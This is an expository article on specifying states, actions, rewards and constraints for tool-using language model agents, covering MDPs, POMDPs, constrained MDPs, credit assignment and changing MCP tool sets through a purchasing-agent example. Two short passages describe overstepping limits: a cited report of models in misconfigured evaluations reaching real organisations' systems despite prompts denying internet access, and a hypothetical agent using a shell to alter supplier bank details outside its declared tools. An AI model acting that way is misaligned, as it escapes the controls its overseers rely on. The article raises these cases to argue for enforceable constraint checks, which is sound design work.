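# Specifying states, actions, rewards and constraints for tool-using language model agents

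## What has to be decided before an agent is optimised

A tool-using language model agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network that produces text, chooses which tools to call, such as a supplier database or a payment system. The model writes a call, and the program around it, the harness, runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the harness ends the run. An episode is one complete run on one task.

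Developers can improve a tool-using agent by training the model with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it has scored well, by searching for a better prompt, or by using a planning algorithm to work out good choices in advance. Before any of this optimisation can start, somebody has to write down what the agent knows at each step, what it may do, what counts as success and what it must not do. This is the agent's specification. Its vocabulary comes from the mathematics of sequential decisions, which includes a basic model, a version for agents that cannot see everything, and a version with constraints.

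### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that acts on a world step by step. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from four components:

- $S$, the set of states the world can be in;
- $A$, the set of actions the agent can take;
- $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
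- $R(s,a)$, the reward the agent can expect at once from taking action $a$ in state $s$.

The model requires the Markov property, which means that once the current state and action are known, knowing earlier states would not change the probabilities of what follows. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Markov Decision Processes* (2025), give the example of a service desk. The state is the number of customers waiting, and at each step the desk works in either a slow mode or a fast mode that costs more. Queue length is enough as a state as long as the chance of serving a customer depends only on the mode. If the clerk also tired after an hour of fast service, the designer would have to include that tiredness in the state.

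A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that picks an action in each state, with or without randomness. To compare policies the designer needs one number for each, and the usual number is the expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all random outcomes when the agent follows $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that $\gamma$ can also be interpreted as giving the agent full rewards but a probability of $1-\gamma$ that the run stops at each step. For a task with a known number of steps, the designer can instead set $\gamma$ to 1 and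 add up the rewards.

An optimal policy is one with the highest $J$, so changing the discount factor $\gamma$ can change which policy is optimal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) separates the designer from the agent and the environment, and uses the reward function and the discount factor together to represent the designer's preferences. On that view, $\gamma$ belongs in the specification with the reward, even if training code usually lists it among the algorithm's settings.

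### Agents that cannot see the state

An MDP assumes that the agent always sees the state, but an agent whose task depends on company records and other people's intentions rarely does. The partially observable MDP (POMDP) keeps the MDP's four components and adds a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation, given the action taken and the resulting state.

Such an agent can keep a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four cells in which the third is the goal and the others look identical. The agent starts with a probability of one third on each of the other three. It moves east, an action that works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west, and it does not see the goal. Its belief is now 0.10 for the first cell and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. After it moves east again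 without seeing the goal, the probabilities for the same cells are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent saw the same thing each time, so it needed memory to narrow down its position. A correctly computed belief contains all the past information relevant to the current state, so the agent can forget the rest.

A language model agent usually acts on the record of past observations and actions instead of calculating a belief. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), the policy chooses each action from this history, which is kept in order and ends with the newest observation. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the POMDP to distinguish agents from earlier language model training. In that earlier training, the state is a single prompt and the episode ends after one response, so the decision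 process has one step and is fully observed. An agent's episode runs over many steps in a partially observed world, with rewards along the way or only at the end.

### Limits on cost

A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds one or more costs, which are quantities that the designer records separately from the reward in order to limit them. Each cost $c_i$ has a budget $d_i$, and the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c_i(s_0,a_0) + \gamma c_i(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 c_i(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big] \le d_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

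The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) states the same condition using extra reward functions whose totals must stay above thresholds. A cost is such a reward with its sign reversed. One of the post's examples is a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus and keep the economy productive. The classic book on the subject, Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), considers a single controller with several objectives, according to its publisher, Routledge.

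The limit applies to the average cost across episodes, so a policy can satisfy it and still incur a large cost in some episodes if costs in the others are low enough. The discount applies to costs too: at $\gamma = 0.9$, an unauthorised payment ten steps into an episode counts about a third as much as one at the start, though it may do just as much harm.

### Why specification comes first

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) is a working paper on agents in regulated businesses, and its title stands for State, Action Space, Reward and Constraints. It argues that an architect must decide what these four components are for the deployment at hand before anyone can solve a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), select a safe-learning algorithm or even evaluate a policy. Textbook problems usually come with the components already specified.

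Put that way, the claim is close to a truism, since an algorithm that maximises something needs something to maximise. Besanson makes it informative by adding that designers of language model agents have to define the states, actions, rewards and constraints themselves. Besanson supports the claim by argument. The experiments compare ways of enforcing constraints on a simulated procurement task, so they don't test whether specifying these things first produces better agents. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of what belongs at the start in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, where their list of an agent's components begins with goals, hard and soft constraints, and budgets for such things as money and delay.

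Developers often search over parts of the specification itself. *MLREF* (2026) describes the reward design problem, in which an algorithm trains a policy on a candidate reward function and a separate fitness function scores the resulting policy. *AT-AT* (2026) keeps the model and harness fixed while its search rewrites the tools' descriptions and code. In *Empowering Large Language Model Agents through Action Learning*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024) had a language model write new actions as Python functions and revise them after failures. The paper reports a 32% improvement in AlfWorld, a simulated household, over an earlier method that learned from written reflections.

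These searches let a designer leave the reward or the tools open, but someone still has to write down how candidates will be judged before the search begins. The reward search needs a fitness function, and the tool search needs a measure of task success. Zhao and colleagues score each candidate set of actions by the agent's success rate plus the share of its steps that executed properly. The components therefore still have to be specified before the agent is optimised, though a designer may specify one as a range of options plus a test for choosing among them.

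Besanson also holds that a complete specification reduces to a CMDP if the system can evaluate each constraint in the time available and any human who has to rule on an action does so while the action can still be undone. The usual mathematical assumptions must also hold, including that at least one policy satisfies all the constraints. Besanson says the formal translation from specification to CMDP is still an open problem.

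### What the designer has to declare

For state, actions and reward, Besanson asks for the declarations below and fills in most of them for a sample procurement agent.

| Component | Declaration | Entry in Besanson's sample |
|---|---|---|
| State | Kinds of input | Purchase orders, supplier records, the state of the budget |
| State | Sources of information, with freshness limits | Orders: 60 seconds; supplier registry: 24 hours; default: 5 minutes |
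| State | Memory: stateless, episodic or persistent | Episodic |
| Actions | Tools with typed signatures | "Create order" takes an amount in euros and a supplier's identifier, and returns an order number |
| Actions | Longest sequence of actions before a forced stop | 8 |
| Actions | Cost of each action, in computing, delay and outside effects | "Create order": computing low, external medium |
| Reward | Weights for the sub-rewards, or a priority order with a tie-breaking rule | Throughput 0.6, cycle time 0.4 |
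| Reward | Time horizon | Daily |
| Reward | Relative cost of the two kinds of error | Blocking a valid order: 1; admitting an invalid one: 50 |
| Reward | Integrity check on any proxy measure | Correlation of throughput with audit pass rate, threshold 0.7 |
| Reward | Rule for crediting an outcome to earlier steps | No entry |

A freshness limit is the age beyond which the agent must treat an observation as stale. A typed signature specifies the kind of value each tool argument must have, so the harness can reject a call that puts a name where an amount belongs. Under a priority order, a lower objective matters only when the options tie on the higher ones. Constraints are declared separately, as hard limits, soft limits or cases for a human to decide.

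A designer can fill in this form and still leave much undecided. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 don't define a trade-off between throughput and cycle time until someone states the units of each. Ratings such as "low" and "medium" need numerical values before an algorithm can add them.

### Why a board game needs so little of this

Van Roy models Tetris as an MDP in a few lines. The state is the configuration of a 20-by-10 board, the actions are left, right, drop and none, and the rules of the game fix the transitions. Chess can be specified in much the same way, and its rules also determine who has won. Two engineers writing chess programs independently would start from nearly the same description of the problem.

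No rulebook defines the states and actions of a language model agent, so teams have to choose their own definitions. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, the state is the content of the context window, the text that the model can read at that moment, and the agent can take actions that change it. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the state is the whole history, which can only grow. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* defines an action as one completion by the model and counts the harness as part of the environment, whereas *AT-AT* counts the harness as part of the agent. None of these descriptions is wrong, but they lead to different optimisation problems.

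Besanson gives four reasons why the choice is hard. The agent assembles part of its state during the run, through retrieval and tool calls, so deciding not to look something up changes the information behind every later decision. The set of tools changes as developers register new ones and vendors withdraw old ones. Even a fixed list of tools can allow an unlimited number of different calls. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* gives each task a snapshot of a changing marketplace of priced tools, but the agent writes the arguments as free text. The reward is rarely one number, and it changes as the people and organisations with an interest in the outcome negotiate over it. The constraints come from law, contracts, ethics and daily operations, and the people who build the agent seldom write them.

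The contrast with games is still one of degree. Van Roy describes a vehicle pursuing a target, where the designer can record both positions or only the difference between them. The difference is enough to compute the reward unless the objective also depends on where the vehicle is.

### The purchasing agent

Consider a company that uses an agent to handle its employees' requests to buy things. All the figures here are invented. For each request the agent can take one of three actions:

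| Action | Value to the buyer | Chance of an unauthorised payment |
|---|---|---|
| Approve directly | 10 | 5% |
| Ask a manager | 6 | 0 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

The 10 includes no deduction for unauthorised payments. A separate cost function equals 1 when such a payment happens and 0 when it does not. The 4 units lost by asking a manager can represent the delay and the use of the manager's time.

Suppose that each request calls for a single decision. If the problem is treated as an MDP with value as the reward, the best policy is to approve everything. Over 100 requests, that policy earns 1,000 and makes five unauthorised payments on average. In the POMDP, the agent cannot see whether a payment would be unauthorised, and its belief that it would be is 0.05 before it looks anything up. Adding the cost with a budget of zero turns the problem into a CMDP. The best policy is then to ask a manager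 every time, which earns 600 over the same requests and makes no unauthorised payments. The two cases use the same model, tools and algorithm, and differ only in the specification. With a budget between zero and 0.05 per request, the best policy mixes approving and asking, in proportions the designer can calculate once the constrained problem is written out in full.

### The order of work

The designer first chooses the time step and the actions, because what an agent needs to know depends on what it has to choose between. At the same stage, the designer chooses the tool set and plans for changes to it. The designer then decides what the state must record and how the agent will build it while it runs. Next, the designer defines the reward, first for a single objective holder and then for several stakeholders, and then sets the constraints. The designer can then write the constrained problem,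 test how much each choice changes the answer, and compare the results with what developers have found when optimising language model agents under constraints. The designer can also check the whole specification before optimisation begins. Some backtracking is normal. For example, if the reward depends on a fact missing from the state, the designer must revise the state.

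## Choosing the time step and the actions

A time step runs from one choice by the agent to the next, so choosing its length also settles what counts as an action. The designer of a language model agent has three reasonable options. An action can be a single token (a word or piece of a word) that the model generates, the complete output of one call to the model, or only the tool call or message that the harness finds in that output.

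Suppose the purchasing agent reads a request, writes 180 tokens of reasoning and finishes with a 20-token call that approves the purchase. If each token is an action, the agent has taken 200 steps. If each complete output is an action, it has taken one step, and the action includes the reasoning. If only tool calls are actions, it has also taken one step, but the action is just the approval call.

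### Tokens, outputs and tool calls

The unit of action changes the other parts of the decision process too:

| Unit of action | State | Transition | Credit for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | The prompt and all the text so far | The text grows by one token, or by a tool's result after a call | Goes to individual tokens |
| One complete output | The input to that model call, or the data behind it | The harness carries out the output and prepares the next input | Goes to outputs, then to the tokens inside them |
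| One tool call or message | The facts on which the effects of the call depend | The tool runs, or the recipient replies | Goes to calls and messages, with a separate rule for the reasoning |

*Agent-R1* (Cheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training framework in which the basic action is a token. The next state after an ordinary token is certain, because it is the old text with that token added. When a token completes a tool call, the next state is less certain, because the same call can return different results.

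In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that this unevenness harms training. They use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come from each state. The text grows by one token at most steps but by a whole block of tool output at others, and a critic that has to fit both patterns drifts towards an average of them. Li and colleagues therefore treat the model's whole response as the action and the full history up to the latest input as the state, so that every transition has the same form.

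*Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also defines an action as everything the model generates in one call. The framework is meant to train existing agents with almost no change to their code. The state is a snapshot of the running program's variables, and the model observes only the part that the program puts in the model's input. One example is an agent that answers questions from documents. The model writes a search query, a search tool returns passages, and the model writes an answer. The query and the answer are the episode's two actions, and the search is part of the transition between them.

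*Step-level MDP*, a project page for Cheng, Ouyang and colleagues' Agent-R1 framework, differs from their paper by treating the model's complete response as the action. The state is the prompt the environment presents at that step. The environment may therefore summarise, shorten or replace the context between steps as part of building the state. Appending everything to the old text is one of many permitted transition rules.

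*SeeUPO* (2026) classifies an episode with a single output as a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees some information, chooses once and receives a reward. The purchasing agent with one decision per request is an example.

Moving from tokens to outputs doesn't change the model's behaviour. If an output $a$ consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, its probability in state $s$ is the product of the token probabilities:

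$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi(y_j \mid s, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

When a tool call is treated as the action, its probability is hard to compute. *Stratagem* (2026), which trains models through self-play in games, splits each response into a reasoning trace and an executable part. Many different traces can lead to the same executable part, so the probability of a call is a sum over every output that contains it, and there are far too many to add up. Training is easier with complete outputs. Prices and costs belong with the calls and messages, because those change the world outside the model.

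The unit also affects the discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the purchasing agent earns its reward of 10 at the last of its 200 tokens. At the first token, that reward is worth about 1.4. If outputs are the actions instead, it is worth the full 10. A designer who works with tokens needs to set $\gamma$ to 1 or very close to it, and to apply the same correction to costs. Because steps count choices rather than hours, a discount per step also treats a one-second database query and a day's wait for a manager the same.

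### How credit reaches an action

Many agents receive a reward only at the end of an episode, so the training algorithm has to determine which choices contributed to it. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) divides this problem into finding which turn mattered and then which tokens within it.

A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), usually does neither. It runs the same task several times and scores each run by subtracting the group's mean reward from the run's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation (Cheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks*). If two of four runs succeed and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the successful runs score $+1$ and the failed ones $-1$. Every token in a run receives that run's score, so a pointless search in a successful run gets as much credit as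 the step that solved the task.

Luo and colleagues assign credit in two stages. The algorithm first assigns credit to each model call in the episode, and then an existing method for single responses distributes that credit among the call's tokens. In the version they tested, every call receives the full final reward. They report steady improvement with this rule on database queries, document questions and mathematics with a calculator, so equal credit can work in practice. But this rule can't distinguish a useful call from a wasted one in the same run.

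A critic can give each response in an episode its own credit. In the version of PPO that Li and colleagues apply to whole responses, each response before the last receives $\gamma V_{n+1} - V_n$, where $V_n$ is the critic's estimate just before response $n$. The last response receives the final reward minus the estimate before it. Suppose an episode has three responses, with $\gamma = 1$, a final reward of 1 and estimates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. The credits are $-0.1$, $+0.4$ and $+0.2$. The first response gets negative credit even though the run succeeded, because the critic's estimate fell after it.

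Li and colleagues report that this version did better than token-level PPO on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The two versions use the same algorithm and differ only in the time step, so the comparison is directly relevant to choosing one. However, it covers only two text environments and models of at most 7 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

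Larger actions also cause a problem for PPO, which divides an action's new probability by its old one and limits the benefit of changes that take this ratio outside a narrow band around 1. The ratio for a whole output is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the product is about 7.3, far outside a typical band of 0.8 to 1.2. Li and colleagues suggest the geometric mean of the token ratios as an option, which would be 1.01 here.

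A method can assign credit to whole outputs and still refine it for individual tokens. *VETTA* (2026) gives an example in which an agent in a simulated household must look at a book under a desk lamp. The agent's three responses receive credits of 1.494, 2.348 and 1.875. The method then adjusts the credit for individual words. In the last response, "desklamp" gains 0.421, for a total of 2.296. In the response that picks up the book, "from" loses 0.695.

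*How Much, Then Where* (2026) warns that, in this last stage, an action's influence grows with its length if the training objective averages over all tokens. With the same credit per token, the purchasing agent's 200-token question to a manager would count ten times as much as a 20-token approval. The designer should therefore check how the training code adds up tokens.

### Where the agent stops and the environment starts

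Of the two developers mentioned in Section 1, one counted the harness as part of the agent and the other counted it as part of the environment. When the optimisation is training, a practical rule is to count whatever training can change as the agent and everything else as the environment. If training changes only the model's weights, the harness belongs to the environment, and its formatting and error messages are part of the transition. Changing the harness later then changes the environment, and the trained policy may no longer suit it.

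Cheng, Ouyang and colleagues divide the environment further, into tools that carry out operations and return raw results, and a separate module that determines how each result changes the agent's state and what reward the agent receives. This division lets a designer distinguish a change in the supplier's database from a change in how the harness presents the data.

Either the agent or the harness can manage memory. If the agent saves notes by calling a tool, saving is an action, and the designer can penalise it. If the harness summarises old messages automatically, the summary is part of the transition, and the agent has no decision to learn about it.

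Many designers place the user in the environment. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "environment" for everything outside the agent, including users, tools and the verifiers that score its work. The software of Cheng, Mishra and colleagues classifies each model output as a reply, a tool call or a decision to stop. It then advances the simulated user and the tools and returns the next observation.

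### When the user can act too

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, simulate technical support for a telephone company, where both the agent and the user have tools that change a shared world. They call this dual control. It is a harder arrangement than one where the user only answers questions and can easily be treated as a source of text. The agent can switch on roaming for a customer's line, but only the user can turn off aeroplane mode on the phone. The agent has 13 tools and the simulated user has 30.

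The formal model is a decentralised POMDP, which has more than one decision-maker. The state contains the company's database, the condition of the phone and the record of everything both decision-makers have done. On each turn, one of them calls a tool or sends a message. They share one reward, which depends on whether the final state meets the conditions for success.

A designer who trains only the agent can simplify this by treating the user's behaviour as a fixed random rule. If $\pi_U(u \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the user responds with $u$ after the agent's action $a$, and $T_U(s,a,u,s')$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after both have acted, the ordinary transition function is

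$$T(s,a,s') = \sum_u \pi_U(u \mid s,a)\, T_U(s,a,u,s').$$

This works as long as the state includes everything the user's response depends on and users keep behaving in the same way. For example, employees who learn which wording gets a purchase approved will write their requests differently, which changes the transition probabilities even if the tools stay the same.

Barres and colleagues measured how much difficulty the user adds by comparing the normal setting with one in which the agent controlled every tool and worked from a written ticket. With the user present, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt fell by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 for o4-mini. These are 2025 models, so the size of the drop may not hold for current ones. The ticket also summarised the problem and stated the criteria for success, so some of the drop may come from the agent lacking this information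 rather than from shared control.

The same benchmark gives a reason to specify the user's actions as well as the agent's. Reviewers found mistakes by the simulated user in 16% of conversations in the telephone domain, compared with 40% and 47% in two other domains where the user had no tools. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the tools, which limit what the simulated user can do, but the domains also differ in other ways.

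The manager and the employee are both part of the purchasing agent's environment. The employee shares a little control, because they can edit or withdraw a request while the agent is working on it. An approval should therefore apply only to the version of the request that the agent has read.

### Writing an action down

The framework of Cheng, Ouyang and colleagues describes a tool by its name, purpose and parameters, including each parameter's type and whether it is required. This is enough for a model to write a valid call. The description leaves out other facts that the optimisation needs, namely when the call makes sense, what it uses up and whether it can be undone.

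A fuller declaration has seven fields. A precondition is a fact that must hold before the harness will run the action, the price is what the action uses up, and side effects are changes beyond the result the agent receives. The purchasing agent's three actions could look like this:

| Field | Approve directly | Ask a manager | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `approve_purchase` | `ask_manager` | `decline_purchase` |
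| Typed arguments | Identifier and version of the request | Identifier of the request; question as text | Identifier of the request; reason from a fixed list |
| Precondition | The request is open and this is its latest version | The request is open and it has a responsible manager | The request is open |
| Price | None | 4 units, already taken off its value | None |
| Side effects | An order and a payment, with a 5% chance that the payment is unauthorised | A delay, use of the manager's time, and an authorised payment if the manager agrees | A refusal to the employee |
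| Reversibility | Until the payment leaves the company's account | The manager's time is gone for good | The employee can submit the request again |
| Ends the episode | Yes | Yes, after the manager decides | Yes |

A designer can easily double-count the penalty for asking a manager. If they enter a reward of 6, which already includes the 4-unit penalty, and then subtract the 4 units again, they would value the action at 2 instead of 6.

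Asking a manager also covers several events: the agent sends a question, the manager answers, and the company may then pay. The value of 6 covers the whole sequence. If the designer made each tool call a separate step, asking would no longer end the episode, the agent would need another action to carry out the manager's decision, and 6 would become the expected total from asking onwards.

Reversibility should have a separate entry for each kind of action, because one agent can take both harmless and serious ones. Besanson gives the example of a customer service assistant that answers simple questions and makes credit decisions in the same conversation. With separate entries, only the serious actions need the heavier controls. Each entry should state how long the action can be undone, since a manager's objection is of little use after the money has been paid out.

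The designer also has to separate actions that end an episode from other ways it can end. In the system of Tang and colleagues, the simulated user can finish a task by returning an empty message, and the run also stops when it reaches a limit on length or turns. Those endings belong to the transition. The agent still needs a way to end the episode itself, and sometimes the correct way is to transfer the problem to a person, as in some of the telephone tasks in *τ²-Bench* that the agent cannot solve.

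### Free text in the arguments

*AdaStep* (2026) writes the action set of a text-producing agent as $\mathcal{V}^n$, where $\mathcal{V}$ is the model's vocabulary and $n$ is the maximum output length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a free-text argument of 20 tokens can take $10^{100}$ values.

Types quickly reduce the number of possible actions. If an approval consisted of one of 500 registered suppliers and an amount in cents up to 10,000 euros, there would be 500 million possible approvals. If the agent instead chooses from 100 open requests, and the harness takes the supplier and amount from the latest recorded version of the request, there are 100.

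A language model can choose from a huge set of actions without listing them, because it writes its choice one token at a time. The size of the set matters more to a solver that compares every action, and to the people who test the agent, who can check 100 approvals one by one but not 500 million. The short list also prevents the agent from mistyping an amount, because the agent no longer writes the amount itself.

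The restriction makes the agent less flexible. An agent that can only approve a stored request can't correct an obvious mistake in it or approve half the order. The declarations above therefore allow free text in the question to the manager, where unusual cases need explaining and a person will read the result, but not in the call that moves money.

Restrictions can also leave a state with no permitted actions. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that this can happen when a designer removes forbidden actions from each state, and that any run reaching such a state is invalid. An agent can avoid these states if it knows exactly where each action leads. The purchasing agent doesn't know what employees and managers will do next, so it needs at least one permitted action in every state where it has to choose. Declining can be that action because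 it requires only an open request. If an employee withdraws the request, the harness should end the episode.

### Declared actions and reachable actions

The tool declarations list what the designer intends the agent to do, but the agent's possible actions depend on the permissions, passwords and network connections available to its tools. The intended and possible actions are nearly the same when every tool performs one narrow operation, but a general tool can make them very different. A shell, for example, runs any command the agent writes, so this single declared tool may add thousands of possible actions.

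Suppose the purchasing agent had a tool for running arbitrary commands on the company's database. The agent could mark a request as approved, or change a supplier's bank details, without ever calling `approve_purchase`. A cost function based only on approval calls would record 0 for an unauthorised payment. The designer should calculate this cost from the payment records, which show the payment however the agent caused it.

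A model may be able to take an action even if its prompt rules it out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models in misconfigured evaluations reached the real systems of three organisations, even though their prompts said there was no internet access. Besanson's framework requires every executable action to pass through at least one point where the system can enforce its constraints. Engineers verify this by inspecting every route through which the system can act. A hidden route counts as a violation even if each action taken through it would have passed the checks.

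Replacing a general tool with several narrow ones brings the two lists closer together, and a purchasing agent loses little by this. But an agent that writes software often needs a shell. Its designer can't list every command, so the declaration should state which files, accounts and network addresses the shell can reach. Someone should test those limits before the agent runs and review them whenever a developer adds or removes a tool.

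### Signs of a bad choice

Frequent invalid calls are the easiest problem to see, because the harness already rejects them and can count them. The count is more useful when broken down by tool and argument. If most rejected calls contain a supplier's name where the tool expects an identifier, the signature probably suits the database better than the agent. The designer can change the signature without changing the model and see whether the rate of invalid calls falls. Calls that fail their preconditions often do so because the agent can't see the fact the precondition depends on.

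A missing action is harder to notice, since the agent will usually pick the closest available one and make a valid call. The purchasing agent has no way to ask an employee for more information. If many requests arrive without a delivery address, the agent has to decline them or send each one to a manager. The log then shows employees resubmitting the same requests, or managers answering questions that have nothing to do with authorisation. More training won't solve this, because the agent would still have no action for requesting the address.

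The most serious sign is an effect that no declared action accounts for. Every payment in the company's records should match either an approval by the agent or a decision by a manager. An unmatched payment may come from a person or program that the designer left out of the environment, from a side effect missing from a declaration, or from a way to make payments without the declared tools. Until someone finds the cause, the designer can't trust the transition probabilities or the measured cost of any policy.

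## Specifying a tool set that changes

A tool declaration describes a tool as it was when the designer wrote the declaration. Tools then change for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as when a vendor replaces an interface, another department adds a service, or an engineer fixes a bug. The designer therefore has to specify both what the action set contains today and how it can change.

### Four kinds of change

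| Change | Example for the purchasing agent | Effect on the decision process |
|---|---|---|
| A tool appears | A tool for asking the employee for missing details | The action set grows |
| A tool disappears | The company withdraws `decline_purchase` | The action set shrinks |
| A tool's signature changes | `approve_purchase` now requires a department code | Old calls become invalid and new ones become possible |
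| A tool's behaviour changes under the same signature | `approve_purchase` now releases the money at once instead of overnight | The action set stays the same, but the transitions, rewards or costs change |

In theory, adding a tool can't make the best policy worse, because the agent can ignore it. Removing a tool can't improve the best policy, and in a constrained problem it may leave no policy that satisfies the constraints. Changing a tool's signature is like removing one set of calls and adding another, except that the agent may keep writing the old calls out of habit.

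A change in a tool's behaviour is the hardest kind to notice, because the agent writes the same call as before and the harness still accepts it, even though the probabilities of the call's outcomes have changed.

### How an agent finds out what tools exist

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. The harness acts as a client, and each program that offers tools is a server. The harness sends a `tools/list` request, the server returns its tools' declarations, and the harness puts some or all of them in the model's input. The model can then call tools built after it was trained.

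Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, a server declared whether it would send notices when its tool list changed. In the revision of 28 July 2026, the client has to request them. According to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), notices now travel on a single stream, which the client opens with a `subscriptions/listen` request. The client specifies which kinds of notice to receive, such as `toolsListChanged`, and the Model Context Protocol specification forbids the server to send any other kind. A harness that never subscribes can detect a change only when it next fetches the list.

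According to the Model Context Protocol project's account of the same revision, clients may reuse a saved tool list until a time limit set by the server runs out. The list can therefore be out of date even when both sides follow the rules. This limit is like the freshness limits in Besanson's form, but it applies to the actions instead of the data.

The notice contains little information. Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*, a guide for TypeScript developers, gives an example in which registering a tool, editing its description and disabling it produce three notices with the same name. The client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the old one to find out what changed. If a developer changes only the code behind a tool, the list stays the same, so there is nothing to announce.

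Clients can also ignore the notices. A user on the forum of the code editor Cursor describes servers that start with one tool and register the rest after a login or a request (*MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*). If the client doesn't act on the notice, the model never sees the other tools. One forum post doesn't establish how common this is, but a designer can check for it in minutes by adding a dummy tool during an episode.

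### Writing change into the mathematics

Designers can choose among several models of change:

| Model | Notation | Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version per episode | $\mathcal{A}^{(v)}$, with $v$ constant during the episode | No tool changes during a run | Runs that last for days |
| Set that depends on the state | $\mathcal{A}(s)$ | The state records everything that determines which actions are allowed | Availability depends on something the state leaves out |
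| Random availability | $\mathcal{A}_t \subseteq B$, drawn with probabilities $P_s$ | The full set $B$ is known, and each draw ignores earlier ones | Long outages and entirely new tools |
| Growing set | $\mathcal{A}_k = \mathcal{A}_{k-1} \cup U_k$ | New actions $U_k$ resemble old ones | Withdrawn tools and unfamiliar ones |
| Search as an action | $\mathcal{K}_{t+1} = \mathcal{K}_t \cup R(q_t)$ | A query $q_t$ can find the right tool from its description | Poor descriptions, or an agent that doesn't know it should search |

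In the last row, $\mathcal{K}_t$ is the set of tools the agent knows about at step $t$, and $R(q_t)$ is the set of tools that the search returns.

The simplest choice is to treat the tool version $v$ as fixed within each episode. A designer can often ensure this by keeping the old tools running until every episode that started with them has ended. Otherwise, because the purchasing agent may wait a day for a manager, its episodes could begin under one version and finish under another. If the company can't keep old versions running, $v$ must be part of the state.

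The preconditions in Section 2 make the tool set depend on the state, since the agent can decline a request only while the request is open. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines any sequence of action sets into one large set, in which actions that are invalid at a given moment are impossible or give no feedback. This is convenient in a proof, but a designer can't list tools that don't exist yet.

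#### Random availability

Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*, developed the theory for tools whose availability varies at random. They use a small example to show why a planner must account for availability. In the first of two states, the agent can stay or move to the second, earning 1/2 either way. In the second state, both actions lead back to the first. One earns 0 and is always available, while the other earns 1 but is available only with probability $p$. A planner that assumes every action is available always leaves the first state, and averages $(1/2 + p)/2$ per step. At $p = 0.2$ that is 0.35, whereas an agent that stays in the first state earns 0.5.

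One solution is to include the set of available actions in the state, which gives an ordinary MDP. With 20 tools, however, this can multiply the number of states by $2^{20}$, or about a million. Boutilier and colleagues prove that an optimal policy can instead be a ranked list of actions for each original state, from which the agent takes the highest-ranked action available. This works because the long-run value of an action doesn't depend on which other actions are available at that moment. The proof covers a single reward without budgets.

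If the tools are available independently of one another, the value of a state is

$$V = \rho_1 Q_1 + (1-\rho_1)\rho_2 Q_2 + (1-\rho_1)(1-\rho_2)\rho_3 Q_3 + \cdots$$

where $Q_i$ is the value of the action ranked $i$ and $\rho_i$ is the probability that it is available. Ranked by value alone, the purchasing agent's actions are approving (10), asking a manager (6) and declining (0). If the tools for approving and asking each work 90% of the time and declining always works, a request is worth $9 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 6 = 9.54$. If both tools run on one server that is up 90% of the time, it is worth only 9, because the fallback fails together with the tool it should replace.

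Long outages violate the assumption that the available tools are drawn independently at each step, since a tool that failed a minute ago will probably fail again. The designer can fix this by adding each tool's last known status to the state. The learning method of Boutilier and colleagues requires data that include the available set at every step as well as the action taken. A harness that logs only the calls will not record the available set.

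#### Actions nobody has seen before

Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019), in *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, let new actions arrive between episodes without a known full set. They assume that each action corresponds to a point $e$ in a hidden space, and that nearby points have similar effects:

$$\lVert P(s' \mid s, e_i) - P(s' \mid s, e_j) \rVert_1 \le \rho \lVert e_i - e_j \rVert_1.$$

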